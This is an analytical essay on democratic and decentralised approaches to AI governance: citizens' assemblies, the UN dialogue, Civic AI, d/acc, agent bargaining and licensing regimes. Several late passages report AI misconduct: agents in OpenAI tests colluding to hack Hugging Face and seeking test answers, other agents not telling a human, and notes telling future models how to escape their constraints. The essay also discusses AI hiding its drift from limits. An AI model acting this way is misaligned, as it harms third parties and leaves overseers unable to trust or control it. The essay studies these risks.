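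A second global assembly, on food and climate, began in January 2026. Its 105 members came from more than 60 countries and met online for 42 hours over seven weeks. They agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026). One recommendation would reserve at least three quarters of farm subsidies for sustainable practices. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions.

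Rich Wilson, who wrote the article, helps to run the foundation behind the assembly, and the sample was deliberately skewed toward poorer and more vulnerable regions. Even so, the subsidy proposal is good evidence that strangers from many countries can agree on a specific measure that would cost powerful interests money. A similar assembly on AI might produce more than broad principles if organisers asked for precise rules. Whether governments will act on the 2026 recommendations is still unknown.

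### What governments have set up

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the broadest official forum. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It will meet again in New York in May 2027.

eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that everyone attending the dialogue had to represent a government or an accredited organisation. Civil society groups sent more written views than any other kind of participant, and over half of all written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. The consultation was wide, but citizens chosen by lot had no seat.

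A new scientific panel opened the meeting with a preliminary report, in which it warned that AI's capabilities were growing faster than the means of managing its risks. The panel gives experts an official route to governments. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) want a formal route for evidence from affected communities too, with the same standing as the scientific and governmental processes.

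Campaigners had proposed a citizens' track. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls for "docking points", places in official meetings where delegates must hear and respond to the results of public deliberations. These could draw on the collection described in the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), which covers more than 80 public exercises on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants. But in Geneva the campaign had only side events, including a breakfast meeting.

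The governments' own agreement was very general. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence that the co-chairs found: AI's benefits must be weighed against its risks, poorer countries need more capacity, human rights and especially children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. None of these specifies anything an AI lab should do differently. The mandate also excluded military AI, as Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* explains. The United States stayed away, and the UN cannot enforce whatever the other countries agree.

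The international AI summits are separate from the UN. Civil society and academics have had limited influence on their agendas and outcomes, and there is no sign that the Delhi summit in February 2026 gave ordinary citizens a formal role. The campaign for a citizens' track grew out of a research symposium held alongside the Delhi summit. The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, may be the campaign's best opportunity, because the Swiss foreign ministry has helped to fund the campaign.

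Britain wants a firmer agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quickly report incidents to governments and the public.
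- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is preparing standards for discussion, and these could become real rules. But the announcement mentions no citizens' forum, and the public's role is to receive information and feel confident. Burnham says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose people cannot vote their rulers out.

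There is time to add a forum. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) notes that the G20 summit in Manchester is in November 2027. The two global assemblies met for only seven and 11 weeks, though recruitment and preparation take much longer. Rushed preparation in 2021 left organisers short of sleep and members with text-heavy materials. Agreement between governments will itself be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles.

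### People or countries?

If a global assembly of 100 gave everyone an equal chance of a seat, India and China would each have about 17 members and the United States about four. Taiwan would usually have none. If each country had one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, India and China would together have about 1% of the votes, despite having more than a third of the world's people.

An assembly could measure support by person, which treats individuals as equals, or by country, which protects small nations from large ones. The European Union combines the two by requiring most decisions of its member governments to have the support of 55% of the countries, containing 65% of the people. A similar test for the assembly's recommendations would suit Plurality's preference for support across groups. Multiplying the support in each country, as Polis does with opinion groups, would go too far, because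 strong opposition in one country could block a proposal that everyone else wanted.

A small assembly also cannot show what any one nation thinks. Four Americans are too small a sample to represent American opinion, as the American government could fairly point out. Parallel forums measure national opinion better. If the 503 participants in the 2025 forum were split evenly, each national result would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

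### People who cannot speak freely

Saudi participants in Meta's 2024 forum discussed how an agent should remember a user's preferences, a topic that carries little political risk. If a forum were about government surveillance, some people would refuse to join and others would give the answers they thought the authorities wanted. The local organisations that recruit and assist participants might also need the government's permission to operate.

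Leaving these countries out would silence people who already have little say, and excluding China alone would remove about a sixth of humanity. Organisers could keep names secret, hold a private final vote, and publish the results with and without the countries where people had reason to be afraid, but these measures would not protect someone whose government was listening to the call. As a similar precaution, Curato and colleagues identified the members they interviewed only by region.

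### Who chooses the questions?

Sponsors can influence a forum without falsifying anything. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in the five countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI", and connects this with the coming of "personal superintelligence". That reading fits the results, but it also suits Meta's business plans. Stanford's summary of the same forum fits the results too, but gives more weight to people's desire for control and their discomfort with agents that act without telling them.

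Taking part in a forum may improve people's opinion of AI, which would help a sponsor that sells it. In several countries, participants viewed AI more favourably after the 2024 forum, and the share of Turkish participants who had used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants may simply have learned what AI could do. Whatever the reason, the sponsor has an interest in the result, so someone else should choose the experts.

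The 2025 forum made some progress by having academics and nonprofit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, check the briefing material for balance. But balanced material cannot make up for a question that leaves out the most important choice. Curato and colleagues recommend giving people outside the organising team a way to influence the agenda. In a forum on AI, participants could spend an early session deciding what to discuss, and might then ask whether companies should build a system at all.

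Consulting citizens quickly makes dependence on companies worse. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes using the big chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, starting within months. Live online discussions would then test the resulting draft, and national assemblies and a global assembly could amend or replace it. As a sign that this is possible, Landemore cites Anthropic's use of an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week.

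Landemore accepts that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that models can compress the diversity of human moral views. The later stages are meant to correct these problems, but they are slower and need public money, so the companies' first draft may be the only one finished.

### Why would a government accept the result?

Landemore compares the outcome to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration and many governments violate it, but campaigners cite it and states that ignore it suffer some damage to their reputations. A global set of principles for AI could gain influence in the same way. Landemore adds that countries which refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips.

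Reputational pressure works slowly, over decades in the case of human rights, which may be too late for a fast-moving danger. The threat to withhold chips would also be weakest against the United States, where it matters most, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

Governments have more reason to listen to advice they have asked for. Ireland used citizens' assemblies to break political deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion, which politicians stood to gain from resolving. Britain could face a similar deadlock in 2027 if the G20 cannot agree on what independent testing should involve. It could ask parallel assemblies in several member countries to consider the same draft rules, and persuade governments to promise, before the results are known, that they will reply publicly.

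The United States would probably be the hardest country to persuade. Its government stayed away from a meeting of 163 countries, so it is unlikely to defer to an assembly in which Americans hold four seats. Members of Congress might find it harder to dismiss several hundred Americans who had studied the same evidence as people in India and Nigeria and chosen the same rule.

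## What other designs seek coordination without a centre?

A global assembly can only advise governments, and some may ignore its advice. Four other proposals are meant to manage AI and its dangers without waiting for global agreement. Tang and the Oxford researcher Caroline Green want communities to run their own small AI systems. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, suggests that AI agents could bargain on their owners' behalf. The political philosopher Danielle Allen and her colleagues want democratic governments to invest and regulate much more.

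### Civic AI

In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green propose many small AI systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. They call each one a Kami, after the Shinto spirits that belong to a particular place. A river's Kami looks after the river and has no role in managing the forest.

The proposal draws on care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's needs and relationships instead of from rules or outcomes. Tang and Green turn it into six principles. If a flooded city used a chatbot to help residents claim emergency money, the principles might work like this:

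1. Attentiveness: the city finds out what flood victims notice and officials miss, for instance that tenants don't have the documents the form asks for.
2. Responsibility: a contract names who answers for the chatbot's mistakes. The supplier sets money aside before the launch, and victims receive some of it if the chatbot fails them.
3. Competence: auditors can trace each decision, and the city tries every change on a few cases first so that it can undo a bad one.
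4. Responsiveness: residents can appeal against a refusal and force a correction. They also write some of the tests that the chatbot has to pass.
5. Solidarity: the chatbot uses open standards, so the city can change supplier without losing its records.
6. Symbiosis: the chatbot handles flood relief and nothing else, and it shuts down on a fixed date.

The Civic AI site illustrates the last principle with an imaginary flood-relief system that runs for six weeks, then hands its maps and records to the housing office. It deletes personal data after 90 days unless people agree to a transfer. In DemocracyNext's *Democracy Needs AI That Listens*, Tang's side treats all six principles as a minimum, so a system that fails any of them is not ready to serve a democratic community.

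One real deployment serves a single person, Tang's father, a journalist of retirement age. He began confiding in OpenAI's GPT-4o after a health scare in 2026, but concluded that the conversations did nothing for his health, his sleep or his relationship with his family, and that only the company collecting the subscription clearly benefited. The family built him a Kami instead, as Kamiya and Tang (2026) discuss in an interview. It runs Gemma 4, a freely downloadable Google model, on an ordinary Mac, and its only outside connection is to the messaging app Signal. Its sole purpose, written by Tang's mother, is for every exchange to give him peace of mind and make him less dependent on the screen.

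Tang says the family's AI system worked beautifully, but is a sample of one. It shows that a family can run a useful AI system and switch it off, but it hardly tests the other principles, because a family doesn't need an appeals process or a contract with penalties.

The case also shows an advantage of small systems. A family can change its own Kami without changing anyone else's, whereas OpenAI could not easily offer GPT-4o only to people it did not harm. When the company withdrew the model, people who had a healthy relationship with it lost it too.

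But the family did not train Gemma, and Tang accepts that the first and most expensive stage of training still happens in large data centres. Adapting a finished model is much cheaper. In a public conversation, Tang and Yangtso used translation software that descends from the Chinese model Qwen. A British version of Qwen had been retrained on principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Thomson Reuters had adapted that version for its own work. A community that adapts a model still cannot be sure that the original has no backdoor.

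This weakens one of the main arguments for Civic AI. The Civic AI team compares thousands of separately owned Kamis to a diverse ecosystem, which no single disease can wipe out. But if most Kamis are derived from three or four models, one flaw could affect a large share of them at once. Being small and local also doesn't make a system democratic. Civic AI's *Inside the Kami* argues that narrow, specialised systems are easier to govern, but concedes that the same system could serve a democracy, a monopoly or an authoritarian state.

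### Could small systems hold out against superhuman AI?

Tang and Green say Civic AI complements technical work on aligning the most capable models but does not solve the problem of controlling them. The Civic AI team assumes that somebody will try to build a superintelligence without limits. It describes Kamis as partial protection that would make such a system less likely to emerge and easier to notice.

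An exchange on LessWrong about whether even this is realistic led to a longer dialogue between Tang and plex, an AI safety specialist with a decade of experience. plex doubts that AI systems would stay within their limits, because those that spend resources on looking after people would have less left for gaining power. In an invented example, two systems start out equal, but one grows by 10% each period while the other looks after people and grows by 8%. After 50 periods, or about four years if each period is a month, the first is 2.5 times as large as the second.

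Owners would also have reason to loosen the limits, since a system told to build a billion-dollar company will probably earn more if it can do whatever works. plex thinks that hiding how far a system has moved in this direction is much easier than detecting it. A capable system that can modify itself might also extend its own powers.

Tang replied that manufacturers gave up Freon, a profitable chemical that damaged the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased it out, set deadlines before alternatives were commercially viable, which forced companies to develop them. If most large AI developers accepted limits, they could police the rest, especially where defence is easier than attack.

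plex answered that nobody has ever held back a technology as valuable as AI. That seems right, and Freon is also an awkward precedent for a design without a centre. Governments enforced the Montreal Protocol, partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, so it supports a treaty on AI more than it supports Kamis.

plex and Tang came closest to agreeing on a more modest idea, that communities that coordinate better might recognise that the next step in AI is unsafe and agree not to take it. plex would count this as a win, and ranked Tang's work on coordination among the most useful approaches to the problem. But plex still expects a good future with very powerful AI to require a theory of alignment that holds however capable the system becomes. On this view, Civic AI could help people decide to stop, but it could not restrain a system if its builders carried on.

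### d/acc

Tang's hope that defence can become easier than attack comes from Buterin. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues for accelerating technology while favouring the kinds that help people protect themselves over those that help them do harm. The "d" stands for several words, including "defensive", "decentralized" and "democratic", because Buterin wants protection that doesn't put anyone in charge of everyone else.

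Clean indoor air is an example from biology. Ventilation and filters remove a virus without anyone having to know who released it or monitor the population. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and cleaner air prevented 70% of those infections, the number would fall to 0.9 and the outbreak would shrink. Buterin also favours open-source vaccines, which any capable manufacturer could produce.

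In cybersecurity, programmers can write software with computer-checked proofs that it is free of certain kinds of error. Tang and Dan Bricklin, who invented the electronic spreadsheet, have released a version of their spreadsheet program that uses such proofs, according to Kamiya and Tang.

Buterin's examples of information tools include Community Notes. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, he also praises an Android feature that listens to phone calls and warns the user of a likely scam. The analysis happens on the phone, so no company or government receives the conversation. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind Signal, still objected to the feature. The worry is understandable because the same kind of software could be used to detect dissent.

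Much of this technology already exists, and the idea has attracted some investors. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, which helps start companies, set up a programme specifically for defensive technology.

Persuading people to leave profitable but dangerous technologies alone is the harder problem. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* points out that d/acc relies on people building only suitable technologies and admiring others who do the same. That culture might have to last until the year 2200, despite whatever incentives people face by then. Markets and democracy have lasted for centuries, so a durable culture is possible, but attackers need not share it. There is also no good defence against some weapons, such as nuclear missiles.

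Besides relying on culture, Buterin would make people who use, deploy or develop harmful AI liable for the damage. If liability were not enough, he would add a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would work only if three international bodies all renewed their permission each week. The same permission would cover every chip, so the bodies could not shut down one company's chips while leaving a rival's running.

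This is a clever way to prevent favouritism, but any one of the three bodies could halt the world's large-scale AI by refusing to sign, and somebody would have to make every chipmaker install the lock. For the worst dangers, then, Buterin accepts something close to a central controller, though it could only switch things off.

### Agents that bargain

People harmed by an activity can sometimes pay whoever is responsible to stop, rather than defend themselves against it. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the two sides will settle on whichever outcome is worth most to them together. In practice, bargaining takes time, information and lawyers, which economists call transaction costs. Krier suggests that AI agents could make these costs so low that the two sides could often settle without a regulator.

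Suppose a data centre saves $10,000 a month by running noisy generators at night. Quiet nights are worth $80 a month to each of its 200 neighbours, or $16,000 in total. If each neighbour pays the data centre $60 a month to stop, it receives $12,000 and is $2,000 better off, while each neighbour is $20 better off.

Together they gain $6,000. But if negotiating costs each neighbour the equivalent of $40 a month, the total is $8,000 and the deal isn't worth making. If agents can negotiate for $1 each, the total falls to $200 and the deal goes ahead.

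Cheap bargaining leaves several problems unsolved:

- Initial rights. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the data centre would have to pay them at least $16,000 to save $10,000, so it simply stops. The nights are quiet either way, but the neighbours keep the $12,000 a month that they would otherwise have paid. Somebody has to decide who holds the right before the agents can start. If it belongs to the data centre, the company could even threaten to make extra noise in order to be paid not to.
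- Unequal wealth. If the neighbours could afford only $40 each, their $8,000 would not be enough, although they would lose just as much sleep. Richer people might also have better agents. Anthis and colleagues found that an agent's influence in a discussion depends partly on which model it runs on.
- Honesty. Each neighbour pays less by pretending not to mind the noise. If they all claimed that quiet was worth only $45 a month, their offer would come to $9,000 and the deal would fail.
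- Enforcement. The data centre could take the money and run the generators anyway. An independent account could release each night's payment only if a sensor recorded silence, but the two sides would need someone to check the sensor and a court to settle disputes.

A supporter could reply that regulators get things wrong too. A single noise limit for a whole city ignores streets where people would rather have money than quiet, and agents could let each street make its own deal. This argument is strong when the harm is local and reversible, but it fails when the damage exceeds what the offender could pay. A company worth $10 billion cannot compensate people for a $1 trillion disaster, so somebody has to prevent it.

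Nobody appears to have run such a market on a large scale. Habermolt, where people's agents look for statements they can all accept, is loosely similar, but supporting a statement doesn't require anyone to pay, as a bargain does. Tang's talk on archive.tw describes two Habermolt discussions from March 2026. In one, 85% favoured aligning AI through democratic processes instead of fixed values.

### Power-sharing liberalism

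Allen and her colleagues start from the institutions that must already exist for bargaining to work. They belong to a Harvard research network on plurality, but *A Roadmap for Governing AI* relies far more on public money and government agencies than on new ways to vote or trade.

Allen and her colleagues argue that technology should help people flourish, and that people need control over their own lives to do so. Laws on AI mostly protect people from interference, for example by guarding their privacy. Allen and her colleagues think control also means a share in making the rules, and enough economic power to use that share. They therefore want governments to steer technology toward public benefits as well as limit its harms. Their idea of "power-sharing" also covers the workplace, where they want workers to gain power relative to the owners of capital.

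They give governments six tasks:

1. Prevent or reduce harm from making and using AI.
2. Detect new AI capabilities and keep them under human control.
3. Block people who want to misuse AI.
4. Fund research that serves the public.
5. Train and hire enough skilled people.
6. Strengthen democracy itself.

For the most capable models, any laboratory whose research was likely to produce new capabilities would need a licence from a regulator. Laboratories would have to test their models continually and meet set conditions before releasing them. The government would own enough computing power to run its own tests. For low-risk products, an industry board could issue certificates, and the regulator would audit them.

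This division of labour also answers a long dispute over whether governments should focus on present harms, such as biased software, or on possible catastrophes. Allen and her colleagues treat this as a problem of organisation, since existing agencies can deal with discrimination and fraud while a new body watches for dangerous capabilities.

The United States briefly had parts of this system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies with very large amounts of computing power to report it to the Commerce Department, though it did not let the department license them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

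That reversal shows the plan's main weakness, which is that a government can steer technology badly or stop trying. A law would be harder to undo than an executive order, and public laboratories with their own staff and computers would be harder still to abolish. Allen and her colleagues say democracy needs investment too. But a country whose democracy is already failing may not elect a government willing to make that investment.

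### How much does each depend on an effective state?

| Proposal | What people can do themselves | What they need a state for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civic AI | Run, inspect and switch off their own systems | Making large companies let users leave, and buying systems that meet the six principles |
| d/acc | Make and share filters, vaccines and secure software | Paying for protection that mostly benefits others, imposing liability and locking chips |
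| Bargaining agents | Negotiate once rights are clear | Assigning rights, enforcing deals and reducing inequality |
| Power-sharing liberalism | Campaign, vote and take part in public bodies | Almost everything else |

d/acc depends on the state least, at least for its simpler tools. An air filter works under any government, although a poor school may need public money to buy one. Bargaining looks like the most private of the four but needs a trusted court behind every deal.

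Civic AI falls in between. A family can set up a Kami alone, but the Civic AI team does not expect good intentions to be enough against companies that profit from locking people in. It wants governments to buy only AI that outsiders can audit, and to offer simple public alternatives. It also cites a Utah law that requires social media platforms to let users take their connections elsewhere. The team admits the framework still needs testing in countries where the state is weaker or society more divided than in Taiwan.

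In their conversation, Tang and Yangtso distinguish harms that people can repair from harms that they cannot. Communities should try things, make mistakes and copy what works when they can repair the harm. But Tang does not want to leave dangers such as biological weapons to local experiments, and wants tests before anyone deploys a model, with institutions to support those tests.

Tang gives the example of an incident in OpenAI's internal tests, in which AI agents persuaded one another to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few agents did not take part, but none of them told a human. Hugging Face could repair its servers, but even a day or two of disruption at a hospital could be serious. The incident also gives reason not to assume that many AI systems will keep one another in check. Tests before deployment protect the public only if someone can stop a model that fails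 them. Allen's licensing body would have that power, but a community with its own Kami could not stop anyone else's model.

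## Which catastrophic risks could these tools help to handle?

Tools such as Polis and citizens' assemblies mostly help people notice a problem and agree on a response, so how useful they are against a particular risk depends on what else is needed to handle it. The table applies the five parts of coordination capacity to four risks.

| Risk | What the tools can supply | What they lack | Who would have to supply it |
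| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pandemic | Early warnings, and agreement in advance on masks, vaccines and tracing | Power to bind and check DNA suppliers and laboratories | Governments, in nearly every country |
| Large AI-enabled cyberattack | Reports of new kinds of attack | Power to make everyone fix their software, and speed | Software makers, large customers and regulators |
| Race between AI developers | Knowledge of who would slow down if the others did | Verification and penalties | Governments with power over labs and chips |
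| Seizure of power by whoever leads | Knowledge of how many people object | Power to stop the leader in time | Legislatures, courts, inspectors, and officials and soldiers who can refuse |

### Pandemics and cyberattacks

Taiwan started preparing for another epidemic straight after SARS in 2003. In an interview on the podcast Doom Debates (2026), Tang said that people there had discussed masks, vaccines and contact tracing before COVID-19 arrived, so they did not have to start those discussions during an emergency. This may help explain why most people wore masks without a lockdown, though the memory of SARS may have mattered as much.

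An engineered virus also has a maker, who can look for the one DNA supplier that does not screen its orders. A citizens' assembly could recommend who should pay for screening and how to punish companies that skip it. A government would then have to turn its recommendations into law and test every supplier with fake orders for dangerous sequences.

It is hard to keep funding precautions like these. Tang gives the example of stronger cockpit doors before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which would have cost a lot and left a politician able to show only that "nothing happens". Tang therefore prefers precautions that also have benefits in ordinary years. Cleaner indoor air would also prevent colds, while fake DNA orders have no such everyday benefit.

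There may be less time to prepare for cyberattacks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

The public can help to notice attacks. Tang says that in Taiwan's system for scam ads, people mostly need to report new kinds of scam because software recognises the old ones. People and software could divide the work in the same way for other attacks, but finding a weakness is quicker than getting everyone to fix it. In SayIt's *2026-07-29 NHK Interview* (2026), from a public archive of Tang's conversations, Tang recalls that moving websites to secure connections took years and some older servers still do not accept them.

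A large customer can sometimes enforce a security standard. Taiwan's digital ministry worked with the chipmaker TSMC on one that assumes hackers have already got into some supplier's systems. TSMC could refuse to buy from companies that ignore such a standard, without waiting for a new law. But this would affect only its own suppliers, not other vulnerable organisations such as a hospital with an old server.

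Online deliberation also depends on the network it would help to defend. Tang argues in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) that if an attack destroyed video calls and shared documents, countries could not cooperate in real time during the next pandemic, and the virus could do dozens of times more harm. That multiplier is a guess, but Polis and online assemblies would clearly stop working too. Taiwan has some experience with backups. When an earthquake cut off whole regions, Tang's deputy minister took satellite receivers there by helicopter.

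### When would AI developers stop racing?

In September 2026, several rival AI developers agreed publicly that progress should slow down. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and a colleague who stayed, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also backed a slowdown.

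Whether this shared knowledge is enough depends on what a developer would gain by carrying on alone. The numbers below are invented. In each cell, the first number is how good the outcome is for developer A, and the second is how good it is for developer B.

| | B stops | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will stop, A will stop too, because stopping gets it 4 and racing only 3. A races only if it fears that B will race. If p is the chance that B stops, A expects 4p from stopping and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so it should stop when p is above two thirds. A public process that revealed each side's real wishes could raise p above that level without enforcement.

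More rivals make this harder. If A has four rivals and one racer is enough to spoil the agreement, all four must stop. If each is 90% likely to stop, the chance that they all do is 66%, just short of what A needs.

In the second table, a developer that races while the other stops gets 5 instead of 3.

| | B stops | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

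Now A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. They end up with 2 points each although both would prefer 4, and saying so sincerely in every forum would not change the outcome. An agreement holds only if the expected penalty for cheating exceeds the 1 point a developer gains from it. Better verification therefore allows milder penalties. If inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, the penalty has to exceed 4 points, but if they catch 80%, it only has to exceed 1.25.

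Amodei's case for a speed limit fits the first table better. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he writes that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) describes something closer to the second table, in which whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead.

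Anthropic's actions since then look more like the second table. On 30 November, it promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The gap suggests how much less a company will do alone than under a rule that also binds its rivals, although Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step. Anthropic is also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

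Critics think even the legal version is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach the most dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects safety to take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international deal, resuming slowly only if China seemed determined to race. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

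Somebody also has to check whether promises are kept. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Amodei's plan includes offices, badges and company laptops for them. These evaluators could expose a broken promise but would have no power to punish the company.

Amodei lists several agreements that governments could make, from the easiest to the hardest. The easiest is a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by tests of each model before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. This order fits the tables. Hardly any developer gains by helping its customers to make a biological weapon, so assurance might almost be enough. A speed limit is harder to agree on because it restricts what the developers are racing to achieve.

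Taiwan also has a stake in the AI race because it makes most advanced chips. On 17 September, its cabinet responded to calls for an AI slowdown by promising to continue its AI building programme and protect its place in the supply chain (謝, 2026, *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*). The cabinet also cited a basic law on AI, in force since January, and said it would spend two years working out rules on risk and data.

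### Tang on slowing down

Tang has pushed harder for binding rules during 2026. In January, Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, asked whether governments should build a shared off switch into AI chips. Tang called this defensible but politically improbable, and compared it to asking people to give up refrigeration before anyone had a substitute for Freon. Tang wanted better measurement first, along with investment in AI designs that people can inspect.

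In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, in which its models had been looking for the answers to a test. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI had also found notes in which AI systems told future versions how to escape their constraints, according to SayIt (2026). By mid-September, Tang was arguing that voluntary promises would not break the deadlock and that AI needed shared rules like the Montreal Protocol.

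Tang does not want everything to slow down. In the September interview on SayIt, Tang said that useful, well-understood tools such as translation should speed up, and that computing power meant for the systems people understand least should go instead to areas known to be safe.

This has the same problem as a pause, though it sounds milder. A lab that moved its chips from frontier research to translation would fall behind a rival that didn't. Someone would also have to check what each data centre was doing, because the same chips can do either job. Until there are rules, Tang advises people to use small models for everyday tasks and to keep more than one human involved wherever AI works. This advice may protect the people who follow it, but it has little effect on what a lab trains for its own use.

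### Can deliberation keep up?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Taiwan's parliament was fast by that standard, passing a law on scam ads 111 days after the citizens' assembly.

By coincidence, AI performance on one well-known measure doubles over the same period. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported this in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

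At that rate, AI's horizon would double once between an assembly and a law. Taiwan's platforms did not have to verify advertisers until nine months after the assembly, and by then the horizon would have grown about sixfold.

The comparison is only suggestive. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as dangerous. The tasks mostly involve software, and success half the time is a low standard for many uses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do substantially worse when they are scored on the quality of the whole result, not only on what an algorithm can check. The 111-day figure is also misleading, because Taiwan's government was already drafting the law when the assembly met.

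Legislatures don't need to pass a new law every time AI improves. A law that requires each model to be tested before release can stay effective even when models are a hundred times more capable, as long as the tests still work.

Tang's approach relies on having time. In comments on LessWrong, Tang assumed that good enough solutions would arrive during a slow takeoff (a gradual rise in AI's abilities), and expected societies to react quickly once they saw serious harm. The Hugging Face incident is a fair test of the second claim. Within eight weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators. Binding rules were slower to come, and more than four months after the disclosure, Amodei was still proposing what a law should contain.

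On Doom Debates, Tang compared early incidents to small fires that people can learn from before a large one. Shapira objected that a self-improving AI might go through dozens of versions in a week, leaving no time to learn from early incidents. Tang accepted that this could happen and hoped to tie the pace of AI to the pace of governance. But that would require rules already in force.

People can do the slow work of deliberating and making laws before an emergency. Taiwan's epidemic command centre could start work at once in 2020 because the necessary law already existed. An AI law could likewise require a 90-day wait while inspectors test any model that can do most of the work of designing its successor. An assembly could discuss beforehand how much risk justifies a halt, who may order one and when it expires. In the emergency, experts would only have to decide whether a model had reached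 the threshold.

The length of the wait matters because, at METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days and 77% in 90. The threshold could also become outdated, or developers could train their models to score just below it. A standing assembly could review the threshold, perhaps with 120 members serving one-year terms, ten of them replaced each month. Some members would always know the subject, but the assembly would be much easier to lobby than a panel that meets for one weekend, because companies would have months to do it.

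### Does a small lead become domination?

Under steady exponential growth, a proportional lead stays constant. If two labs double their capabilities every year and one starts 11% ahead, it remains 11% ahead. Buterin explains in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* that this changes when growth is faster than exponential.

Suppose each actor's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size (dx/dt = kx², so x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)). A leader starts at size 1 and three rivals each start at 0.9.

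| Leader | Each rival | Leader's size relative to each rival | Three rivals together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 times | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 times | 14.2 |
| 18 | 6.0 | 3 times | 18 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 12 times | 24.8 |

The three rivals together are larger than the leader for the first 95% of the time it takes to grow a hundredfold. They could force it to share during most of that period, but the danger is hard to see because halfway through, the leader is only 1.2 times as large as each rival.

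Buterin's remedy is shared ownership and democratic funding of public goods, tools he argues the guilds of the eighteenth century lacked. Industrial firms displaced those guilds, along with the extended families of the time, because the firms gained so much from their size.

The best arguments for and against this remedy both concern timing. Before anyone has a clear lead, a developer might accept shared ownership as insurance, since it could easily lose. Once ahead, it would probably refuse, so the rule has to take effect while it still looks unnecessary.

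If the public received half of a company's profits but had no votes, the managers would still decide what its AI did. A national rule also would not bind a foreign rival.

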